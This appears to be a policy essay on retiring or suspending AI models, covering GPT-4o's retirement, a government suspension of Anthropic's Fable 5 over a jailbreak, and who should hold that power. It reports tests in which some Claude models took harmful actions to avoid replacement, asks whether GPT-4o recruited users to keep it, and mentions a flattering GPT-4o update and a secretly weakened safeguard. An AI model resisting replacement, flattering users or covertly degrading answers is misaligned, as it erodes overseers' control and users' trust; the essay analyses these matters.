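Here is an invented example. The old model causes 10 units of harm per user each year. After the withdrawal, 70% of users move to a substitute that causes 8 units, 20% evade the measure and suffer 15, perhaps through an unfiltered copy, and 10% quit and suffer none:

(0.7 × 8) + (0.2 × 15) + (0.1 × 0) = 8.6

Harm falls from 10 to 8.6, so the gain is lost if the transition itself adds more than 1.4. The gain would also be lost if the substitute were as harmful as the original, even though a tenth of users had quit. More evasion could have the same effect. If 40% of users evaded the measure and 50% moved to the substitute, harm would be back at 10 before counting any harm from the transition.

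A count of harm has to include harm to third parties. Grok's image tools, for example, did a great deal of harm to the people in the photographs and little to the users. The count also has to include lost benefits, since people who give up a risky but useful tool lose its help. If each person who quit in the example lost help worth 4 units, the total would rise from 8.6 to 9.0.

Evaders may suffer 15 units of harm because the evasion route is dangerous, or because the people who bother to evade were at greater risk from the start. If they were already suffering 15 units before the withdrawal, it neither hurt nor helped them, even though they most needed help.

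Whether a withdrawal reduces harm also depends on the period over which harm is counted. Most of the harm from the transition occurs in the first weeks, while a safer substitute can keep reducing harm for years. If the transition adds a one-off harm of 2 in the example, total harm is higher with the withdrawal than without it after one year (10.6 against 10) but lower after two (19.2 against 20). But AI products change so quickly that many users would face another transition before the second year ended.

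### Applying it to GPT-4o and Fable 5

Nobody knows *h0* for GPT-4o, because the lawsuits cannot show the average harm and many other users valued the model for comfort or work. The harm from its substitutes is also uncertain, because Keeman and Keeman did not test GPT-4o's main successor.

Users who kept using GPT-4o through the API should be counted among those who switched to a substitute, but they were still talking to a version of the same model, probably without ChatGPT's router to intercept sensitive conversations, so the retirement may have increased their risk.

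Other users have had to switch models twice. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* describes a post on a forum for people with AI partners that presented Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the closest alternative to models such as GPT-4o and asked people to sign a petition to keep it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives Sonnet 4.5's retirement date as 30 November 2026. Reddit posts cannot show how many people made the first switch, but they show that a lawful substitute may last less than a year.

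GPT-4o's retirement probably helped people who stayed in ChatGPT and later had a crisis, if OpenAI's current models are as good at detecting crises as the two newer models that Keeman and Keeman tested. Whether the retirement reduced harm overall depends on how many vulnerable users went elsewhere, and nobody has counted them.

The government feared that a small number of attackers would use Fable 5 to harm third parties. The shares in the formula should therefore describe what those attackers did, since millions of ordinary users moving to Opus 4.8 did not affect that danger. Almost none of the attackers could have evaded the shutdown, so its effect on harm depends on how much other models could help them.

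The suspension prevented little harm if attackers could get the same help from rival models, but more if a better jailbreak could have unlocked abilities unique to Fable 5. The public evidence does not show which is true. Either way, the loss to people defending software counts against the suspension.

Some of the disruption to users outlasted the suspension. Anthropic had promised subscribers two weeks of Fable 5 on their normal plans, but they got only about ten days in all, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026). After that they had to buy credits. Any lasting reduction in harm would have come from the new safeguards, because the suspension lasted less than three weeks.

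### Notice and phased limits

Notice reduces the harm caused by the transition because people have time to test alternatives and finish projects, but the old model keeps doing harm during that time. In the invented example, a withdrawal prevents 1.4 units of harm a year, before subtracting the harm from the transition. Three months' notice forgoes a quarter of that, or 0.35 units, so it is worth giving if it reduces the transition harm by more than 0.35. For a model that is merely old, notice is almost always worthwhile.

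Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave 61 days for Sonnet 4.5 and 60 for Opus 4.5, which is due to retire on 22 January 2027. But a model can leave the chat app long before its formal retirement. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 disappeared from the app's menu on 16 January 2026, while the company did not announce their API retirement until April and June. A promise of notice is more useful if it covers the app and the API separately.

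A company can also phase a withdrawal. Character.AI lowered teenagers' daily limit on open-ended chat before removing their access to it. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft gave customers of Copilot Studio, its tool for building business chatbots, time to evaluate the change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and let them postpone the automatic switch once, by 30 days. Phasing also lets the developer see what users do at each step while there is still time to change the plan.

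Closing a model to new users is often the least disruptive first step. South Korea did this when it suspended DeepSeek downloads, and AWS does it in its "Legacy" stage. Existing users are unaffected, and no more people become dependent on the model. This step would do little against an attacker who already has an account.

### Testing the replacement

Whether a withdrawal reduces harm often depends most on the harm caused by the substitute, which the developer can influence by choosing and testing the successor. Anthropic names a replacement for each model it retires and advises customers to test their applications with it well before the retirement date. A business can use these tests to check that its software still works, but not to determine whether people who used the old model for emotional support will be safer with the new one.

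A developer could learn more by moving a random group of users to the successor first. It could then compare how often the two groups discussed self-harm, how well the models responded and how many people left. The developer could not see what happened to those who left, so it would have to survey some of them over time. If it already had strong evidence that the old model was dangerous, it would be hard to justify keeping the comparison group on that model.

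Protesters cared about the quality of the replacement as well as the timetable. Of the posts in Wu's data that demanded fair notice, help with the transition or an adequate substitute, 48% also argued that no equivalent alternative existed and 44% appealed to users' rights. Longer notice alone would probably not have satisfied many of these protesters.

The effect of a withdrawal also depends on what happens to requests for the old model. At Anthropic, they fail with an error message. Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Redirecting requests keeps customers' software running, but the answers, speed and price can change without the customer noticing. This is probably better than an outage for a shop's chatbot, but for a medical service, a visible failure may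 be safer than advice from a model it hasn't tested.

Users also need to know when a restriction affects them, because a customer who doesn't know that an answer has been deliberately weakened won't know to look for a better one elsewhere. AI Central's *Grounded*, a commentary that gets some weekdays wrong, reports that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that secretly weakened its answers to people trying to build advanced AI models. Developers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make such restrictions visible.

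### Moving chats to another model

Exporting chats and settings makes it easier to leave a model. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests letting the new model search past chats and asking it to write instructions for itself based on the user's favourite conversations. The company admits that these steps can only partly reproduce a particular model.

An export can also move the harm to another service. If a companion encouraged someone's delusions, a faithful copy may do the same, perhaps on a platform with weaker safeguards. A readable archive of the conversations is less risky than a file designed to recreate the character, and people may still want to keep it. There is little reason to withhold either from writers and programmers.

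### Legacy access and Anthropic's commitments

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic later uses significantly in-house. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but does not promise to act on them.

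Anthropic gave four reasons for these commitments. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make this less likely. The last reason, which the company called the most speculative, is that retirement might matter to the models.

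Preserving a model's weights makes a mistaken retirement reversible, which is valuable when the decision-maker is unsure about the harm, but users don't benefit until the company runs the model again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's commitments as excellent first steps and argued that the company still had to find practical ways to preserve access.

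Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat app and, on request, to API customers (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It also gave the model a newsletter because the model had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic did not promise similar access to other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

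The petition *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status* asked Anthropic to keep the model available permanently, even at an extra price, or to publish it. It also asked Anthropic not to retire the model before 29 September and to give the promised 60 days' warning. Anthropic met both of these timing requests, but by early December 2026 it had made no general promise of legacy access and had said only that it hoped to make past models available again at some point.

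Legacy access is a good option when a model is retired because of its cost or age and enough people will pay to keep using it. It works poorly when the model harms the people most attached to it, because they are the most likely to request access. Keeping GPT-4o available to anyone who applied might have spared many people grief, while leaving it available to the users OpenAI was most worried about.

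### Deciding in advance when to act

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set thresholds in advance for restricting a model. In one of their examples, the threshold is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then keeps the model running only for approved customers whose work is critical to safety, and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

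They want a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown, because frequent false alarms would teach staff to ignore warnings. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats that these measures need thresholds and continuous monitoring.

This approach suits sudden misuse better than emotional dependence. A filter might detect a pathogen design, but dependence develops over months and may look like ordinary use. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their measures would work against slower social harms. They support their framework with invented scenarios and practice in other industries, which show how a careful company might act but do not prove that the method reduces harm.

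The criteria for restoring a model matter as much as the criteria for withdrawing it. In 2023 the Garante published conditions for ChatGPT's return that OpenAI could work through, whereas officials reportedly began by asking Anthropic for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Users who know the conditions can decide whether to wait or rebuild their work on another model. If the criteria are published, people may also protest against the unmet condition rather than the whole decision.

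A company may aim only to pass the published test. A filter that blocks one known jailbreak can meet a narrow condition and still miss the next one. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing the standard but keeping some test questions secret. O'Brien and colleagues would also involve outside testers and set an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

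### When the danger is urgent

Notice and legacy access both keep the old model running, so they allow much more harm when that model is more dangerous. Suppose the old model in the invented example causes 100 units of harm a year, including for those who evade the measure, and nothing else changes. A withdrawal then cuts average harm from 100 to 25.6, and three months' notice forgoes 18.6 units of harm reduction per user instead of 0.35. No plausible saving in transition costs would justify that. Attackers would also learn from the notice how long they have before the model is withdrawn.

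Exceptions for trusted customers are harder to judge. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's filters. The company considers keeping access for approved customers but shuts everyone out, because the attackers could break into approved accounts. In a milder scenario, the company limits how often people can use the model but exempts customers such as emergency services. The right choice depends on whether the company can secure the exempt accounts, and on what would happen to those customers without the model.

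Preparation can partly substitute for advance notice. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on fallbacks with critical customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow emergency shutdowns and exempt them from guarantees of continuous service, so that a developer does not restore a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation. After a shutdown, the company should first contact customers whose failure could endanger people, such as mental-health and cybersecurity services. Anthropic provided a basic fallback for Fable 5. According to AI Central, error messages were directing developers to Opus 4.8 by 9:59 pm on the day of the order.

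An urgent withdrawal can also begin as a suspension, in which the developer cuts access at once, investigates, and then either restores or retires the model. Users can still get some of the benefits of advance notice, because a company can keep old chats readable and exportable without running the model.

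## Whether governments or developers should hold this power

In June 2026 the US government wanted Fable 5 taken offline against Anthropic's wishes. Four months earlier, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o without any government involvement, although the model's most devoted users wanted to keep it. Hardly anyone disputes that a developer may stop offering its own model. People disagree about whether a government should be able to force a developer to do so, and whether users should be able to prevent a retirement.

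### The case for government power

The argument for government power is that AI models can harm people who never chose to use them. Patients could be hurt if an attacker used a model to disable their hospital's computers, and Grok users have digitally undressed women without their consent. These people have no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel. The developer earns money for as long as the model stays on sale, but pays only part of the cost if it hurts outsiders. A government is supposed to answer to everyone affected, so on this view it should make the final decision.

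The claim about money needs some qualification, because a disaster would also hurt the developer, and Anthropic had put safeguards on Fable 5 that annoyed paying customers. But a company that thinks its safeguards are good enough has a commercial reason to keep thinking so, which makes it a poor sole judge.

Anthropic accepts this argument. On 10 June, two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. Masnick (2026) soon did, writing in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* that Anthropic wanted the government to build it a "regulatory moat". The accusation is a good reason to read Anthropic's proposals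 closely, but it doesn't rebut the point about third parties, which would be just as strong coming from someone with nothing to gain.

### Objections from the Fable 5 order

Officials may act on poor evidence. In its statement on the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology research centre at Georgetown University, gave the reason in a Financial Times report reprinted by The Irish Times: "you cannot fully fix jail breaks in these models". She added that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. If every model has jailbreaks, officials who may withdraw a model for having one can withdraw any model they like. A workable rule has to depend on how much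 harm the jailbreak makes possible.

CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, went further and called the ban "irrelevant". It argued that the government had overstated the danger, and that AI regulation tends to go wrong when it isn't based on demonstrable risk. That standard is too strict for the worst cases. If a model could help someone shut down a power grid, waiting for a real demonstration would mean waiting for an attack. Laboratory tests can provide evidence earlier. The Commerce Department had an office that ran them, but the public never saw the results, which is a better objection to the ban.

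Officials may also favour some companies over others. In MacKenzie's press release *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model*, Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the government must "insulate these decisions from impulse and political favoritism". Carson was objecting to the process, and his group wants the government to have this power. He also said that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations, which an AFP report carried by Japan Today left out.

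Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "simply cartoonish" either way, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, considers the earlier sanctions on Anthropic unconstitutional retaliation and the order an extension of them. A court's preliminary injunction against those sanctions gives some support to the claim about them, though EFF had urged the court to issue it. But the June order relied on a different law and followed a specific report of a jailbreak.

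In reply, a senior government official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed Anthropic's reaction to the reported flaw, saying it had damaged trust. A regulator can reasonably consider how quickly a company repairs a flaw, but "recklessness" is also an easy charge to make against a company that disagrees about whether the flaw matters. Fortune (2026) mentioned an argument that Anthropic might have avoided the crisis with a different political communications strategy. If so, that is a serious criticism of the process, because tactful communication does not make a model safer.

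Reactions depended partly on who was in power. According to AFP, the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks defended the order, and Ball accused such defenders of dishonesty because they had fiercely opposed regulation under President Biden. The defenders may still be right about Fable 5, but their inconsistency is a reason to ask supporters of any such power whether they would trust an administration they opposed to use it.

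In *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that the usual debate between supporters and opponents of regulation overlooks how much discretion each legal tool gives officials. Export controls, he says, give them a great deal. Biden's administration had also planned to use export controls and executive agreements to control access to AI worldwide, without treaties or new legislation. Farrell adds that Anthropic is badly placed to resist such tools because it shares the belief in American technological power that made them possible. If he is right, a change of president would not solve the problem of officials' discretion.

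Others held Anthropic responsible. In *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, Gyges (2026) argued that the company had directly asked for such an order, citing Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But in the quoted passage, Amodei wanted officials to rely on third-party assessment, consider only four risks, and accept safeguards against favouritism. The order met the second condition, since hacking was one of the four risks. But the assessment that prompted the order came from Amazon, which was hardly independent because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Gyges is right in a looser sense, because a company that has warned for years that its technology could be catastrophic should expect some officials to believe it. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* made a similar complaint. It also claimed that the export controls had since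 spread to OpenAI, but this is an overstatement, because OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request and received no order.

Finally, withdrawing a model may achieve little if its substitutes are as dangerous. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. This is doubtful, because the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, and public evidence does not show whether any rival matched Mythos.

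Toner's criticism of the method is stronger. She called export control "very poorly suited to what they are trying to do", because it kept the models from allied governments just when those governments were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the example of the EU, which negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. Export control certainly took a tool away from defenders in allied countries, and its benefit depended on an attack that might never have come.

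Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, wrote on X that a functioning administration would simply have requested more testing or safeguards. Officials say they spent several hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. That is very little time to settle a technical dispute, but Murphy's criticism assumes that officials made no request first.

### The case for leaving it to developers

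A developer knows its model better than any official, and can change it the same day it finds a problem. An agency first has to learn of the problem, obtain data and find people who understand it. Before a release, OpenAI runs standard tests of ability and personality, and its own experts also try the new version to catch problems the tests miss, which the company calls "vibe checks". Regulators seldom have staff with that much experience of one company's models.

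Yet in April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it soon had to withdraw it. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its technical knowledge did not stop it from giving too much weight to what pleased users at the time, and a subscription business also needs to please its users. The episode supports both sides, because OpenAI made the mistake and then corrected it without waiting for a regulator.

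The developer's speed is a good reason to let it act first, but it doesn't show that only the developer should be able to act. Government power matters when the developer refuses to act, because the developer's speed doesn't help then.

Developers also owe their users very little explanation. Runway gave none when it deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, and OpenAI did not explain how it had counted GPT-4o's remaining users. Users also cannot appeal. Complaining to Sam Altman on social media worked in August 2025, but he was free to ignore the complaints, and in February OpenAI did not give way. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that users should have more control over how ChatGPT behaves where this is "safe and feasible", and that it was exploring ways to collect "broader, democratic feedback". But OpenAI would still judge what was safe and feasible, and the offer covered ChatGPT's default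 behaviour, not retirements.

Anthropic found in June that governments can be just as secretive as developers. But a law can require an agency to give reasons and defend them before a judge, as EU law already does for model withdrawals. Developers generally don't have to do either when they retire a model.

### Adults who accept the risk

Some users think the decision should belong to them. One post in Lai's collection compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent taking away a child's plate: "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" The campaign page *Why Keep4o / Timeline* describes people GPT-4o helped with loneliness and language barriers, and claims that removing it violated paying customers' right to choose. In Wu's data, 34% of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason for keeping the model, so having a choice seems to have mattered in itself to those writers.

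The argument is that adults may take risks that fall mainly on themselves, and that an outsider cannot easily judge how much someone who depends on a model for work or emotional support would lose without it. OpenAI accepts part of this. In August 2025 Altman wrote, in a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025), that the company generally planned to "treat adult users like adults", but that this would sometimes mean pushing back to make sure users were getting what they really wanted. The #keep4o movement's Chinese-language press release, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發*, claims that in October he admitted the rerouting had been too restrictive and answered "yes" when a user asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting.

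A right to take a risk does not oblige a company to supply the means. Drinkers may harm their own livers, for example, but they cannot make a brewery keep producing their favourite beer. The argument from choice is stronger against a government that bans a model its developer wants to sell than against a developer that retires its own model. It still has some force against a company that encouraged people to rely on a model and then gave them 15 days' notice before withdrawing it.

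If the allegations about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, are true, a private conversation with a model can also endanger people other than the user, although nobody knows how often.

The argument fails for minors, since people who want wide freedom for adults usually accept limits on children. This justifies an age limit like Character.AI's, but not taking the model from everyone. An age limit also burdens adults, who have to pass the age check.

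People in crisis are a harder case, because they are adults and the crisis may pass. Altman wrote that most users could keep fiction and reality apart but a small percentage could not, and that OpenAI did not want to reinforce a fragile person's delusions. Someone who recovers may well be glad that the chatbot refused to go along with their delusions for an evening. This supports a temporary limit on certain conversations, but it supports retiring the whole model only if the developer cannot reliably recognise a crisis, which is roughly what the Wan complaint alleges about GPT-4o. Many people in no danger would then lose the model to protect a few who are. How many users can justifiably lose it is a moral question that companies currently decide in private.

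The argument from user choice is weakest when the product helped create the wish to keep it. OpenAI gave too much weight to users' immediate approval when it tuned GPT-4o, and Wu records that the company had the old model write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. The #keep4o movement also points to Altman's post of the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. The protesters reasonably conclude that OpenAI owes them something because it encouraged the bond and profited from it, but the same facts make their wish to keep the model a less reliable guide to what is good for them.

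A preference can still matter if a product shaped it, just as people often come to love a town by living in it. Altman suggested a useful test of whether someone wants to use ChatGPT less but feels unable to. Chen, the Doubao user who described her own chats as an addiction and then paid to rebuild the character, would probably meet it. The writer from Tianjin, who used her agent to develop plots, probably would not. Because the test relies on what users want for themselves, a limit based on it would still be consistent with their choice. But it would miss the people who worried Altman more, who feel better after every chat while the chats slowly draw them away from their longer-term well-being.

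### Whether attachment can protect an unsafe model

If flattery makes users attached to a model, and attached users fight to keep it, then a model that badly needs withdrawing could be unusually hard to withdraw. Naito drew a similar conclusion from the protests of August 2025. A later remark seems to fit this conclusion. In November 2025, three months after protesters had brought GPT-4o back, the OpenAI employee known as "roon" said the model was "insufficiently aligned".

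The remark shows what one insider thought, but he gave no test result, and "insufficiently aligned" could refer to anything from flattery to encouraging a delusion. OpenAI's admission that the model had missed signs of delusion and dependency is much better evidence of a defect. The #keep4o press release accuses him of aiming the post at a user in visible distress and treats it as proof that OpenAI wanted to eliminate human connection, though a single deleted post can't prove a company's goal. But he had also written that he hoped the model would die soon, which gave grieving users a reason to distrust whatever OpenAI later told them about safety.

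The history of GPT-4o only partly supports the claim. Protest from attached users kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months, and according to the Wan complaint, it wrote a schedule for stopping her seizure medicine during that time. If the complaint is accurate, the reversal may have done very serious harm. But safety was not OpenAI's reason for removing GPT-4o in August, and the company went ahead with the February retirement even though the protest on X had grown. OpenAI may also have put off other changes for fear of a backlash, but outsiders cannot observe that.

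Lai's and Wu's collections of posts contain abundant evidence of users defending a model, but that is different from a model recruiting defenders. Some people were even building their own versions of GPT-4o as its retirement approached, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. A psychologist in that article attributed the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones", an explanation that does not require the model to have done anything on its own behalf.

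The evidence for recruitment is very thin. In August 2025 roon wrote that he had received quite a few private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, and that "many of the messages are clearly written by 4o". Another X user replied that the scary thing was that they weren't. Neither user offered a way to check, in the exchange as Kellogg reproduced it. Even if roon was right about the style, people used GPT-4o to write many things, so someone who wanted to persuade OpenAI might naturally have asked it to draft the appeal.

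To show that GPT-4o recruited users, researchers would need chat logs in which it urged users to campaign for it when they had not asked for help with a campaign. They could also run an experiment, telling GPT-4o in some conversations that it was about to be retired and in others that a different model was. If it encouraged protest much more often in its own case, that would be evidence of recruitment. No such study of GPT-4o seems to exist. Anthropic found that some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement in fictional scenarios, which is a reason to test this, but those tests involved different models, and Anthropic does not mention rallying users in its summary.

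A simpler mechanism could produce much the same result without any such behaviour. A developer that keeps the versions users rate highly will tend to end up with models that people want to defend. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update is consistent with this, although people stayed attached to GPT-4o after the company withdrew that update. A developer could address the problem by giving less weight to immediate approval in training, without treating the protesters as if they were speaking for a chatbot.

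Protests can also alert a company that users rely on a model more than it had realized. In another August post, roon wrote that strange things were happening with GPT-4o "on a scale I didn't appreciate before the attempted deprecation".

### Limits on a power to withdraw

Many critics of the June order would accept a government power with better limits. In their open letter, quoted by DIGIT, the security experts acknowledged that not all of them wanted AI regulation. If regulation came, they asked for scientific evaluation, democratic rule-making and no more intervention than public safety required. They also wanted companies to have "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026), which Fable 5's developer did not get.

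The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) released in June sets out a more detailed plan. The power would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. One option is to let an agency act only on specified violations, including a missing or compromised independent evaluation, and an evaluation or risk assessment that finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

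The table applies the main proposed limits to the Fable 5 order.

| Limit | What might have changed in June | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders that expire | Commerce would have had to convince a court or let the order lapse | The suspension lasted under three weeks, so a longer deadline would have made no difference |
| Published evidence | Outsiders could have compared the government's fears with its test results | A full account of a jailbreak helps attackers |
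| Equal treatment of comparable models | Officials would have had to test rivals by the same standard | Someone has to decide which models are comparable |
| Fast court review | Anthropic could have contested the facts as well as the law | Judges may defer to officials on national security |

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticizes the decision because a few people made it behind closed doors, based on reports the public could not read. Keeping the jailbreak technique secret was defensible, but an agency could still publish its conclusions and show the technique to a judge and independent testers, much as Anthropic showed Amazon's report to an outside expert.

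A rule applied equally to all developers might still have restricted Anthropic. If it covered only Mythos-class models, it would have applied to Fable 5 and, in the officials' view, to no rival model then on sale. The later delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that the government intended to apply its standard to other developers too, but OpenAI agreed to the delay when asked, so nobody had to explain the standard.

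Anthropic's plan has a weakness that benefits developers. When the agency is not allowed to act on its own assessment of risk, it depends on the developer's risk reports and on evaluators the developer hires. This protects companies from political favouritism, but officials who learned of a dangerous jailbreak after a release might have to wait for an evaluator to confirm it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests assigning highly rated ones at random.

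Limits on this power can also leave it with little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework in which the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot block one. Developers may go ahead if the office misses its deadline, so the requirement would depend on the office having enough staff to finish on time. The institute suggests that with roughly five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

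All these proposals target sudden, catastrophic harm. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. It does not cover an AI companion that slowly feeds one person's delusions, so under that plan the developer of a model like GPT-4o would still decide whether to keep or retire it.
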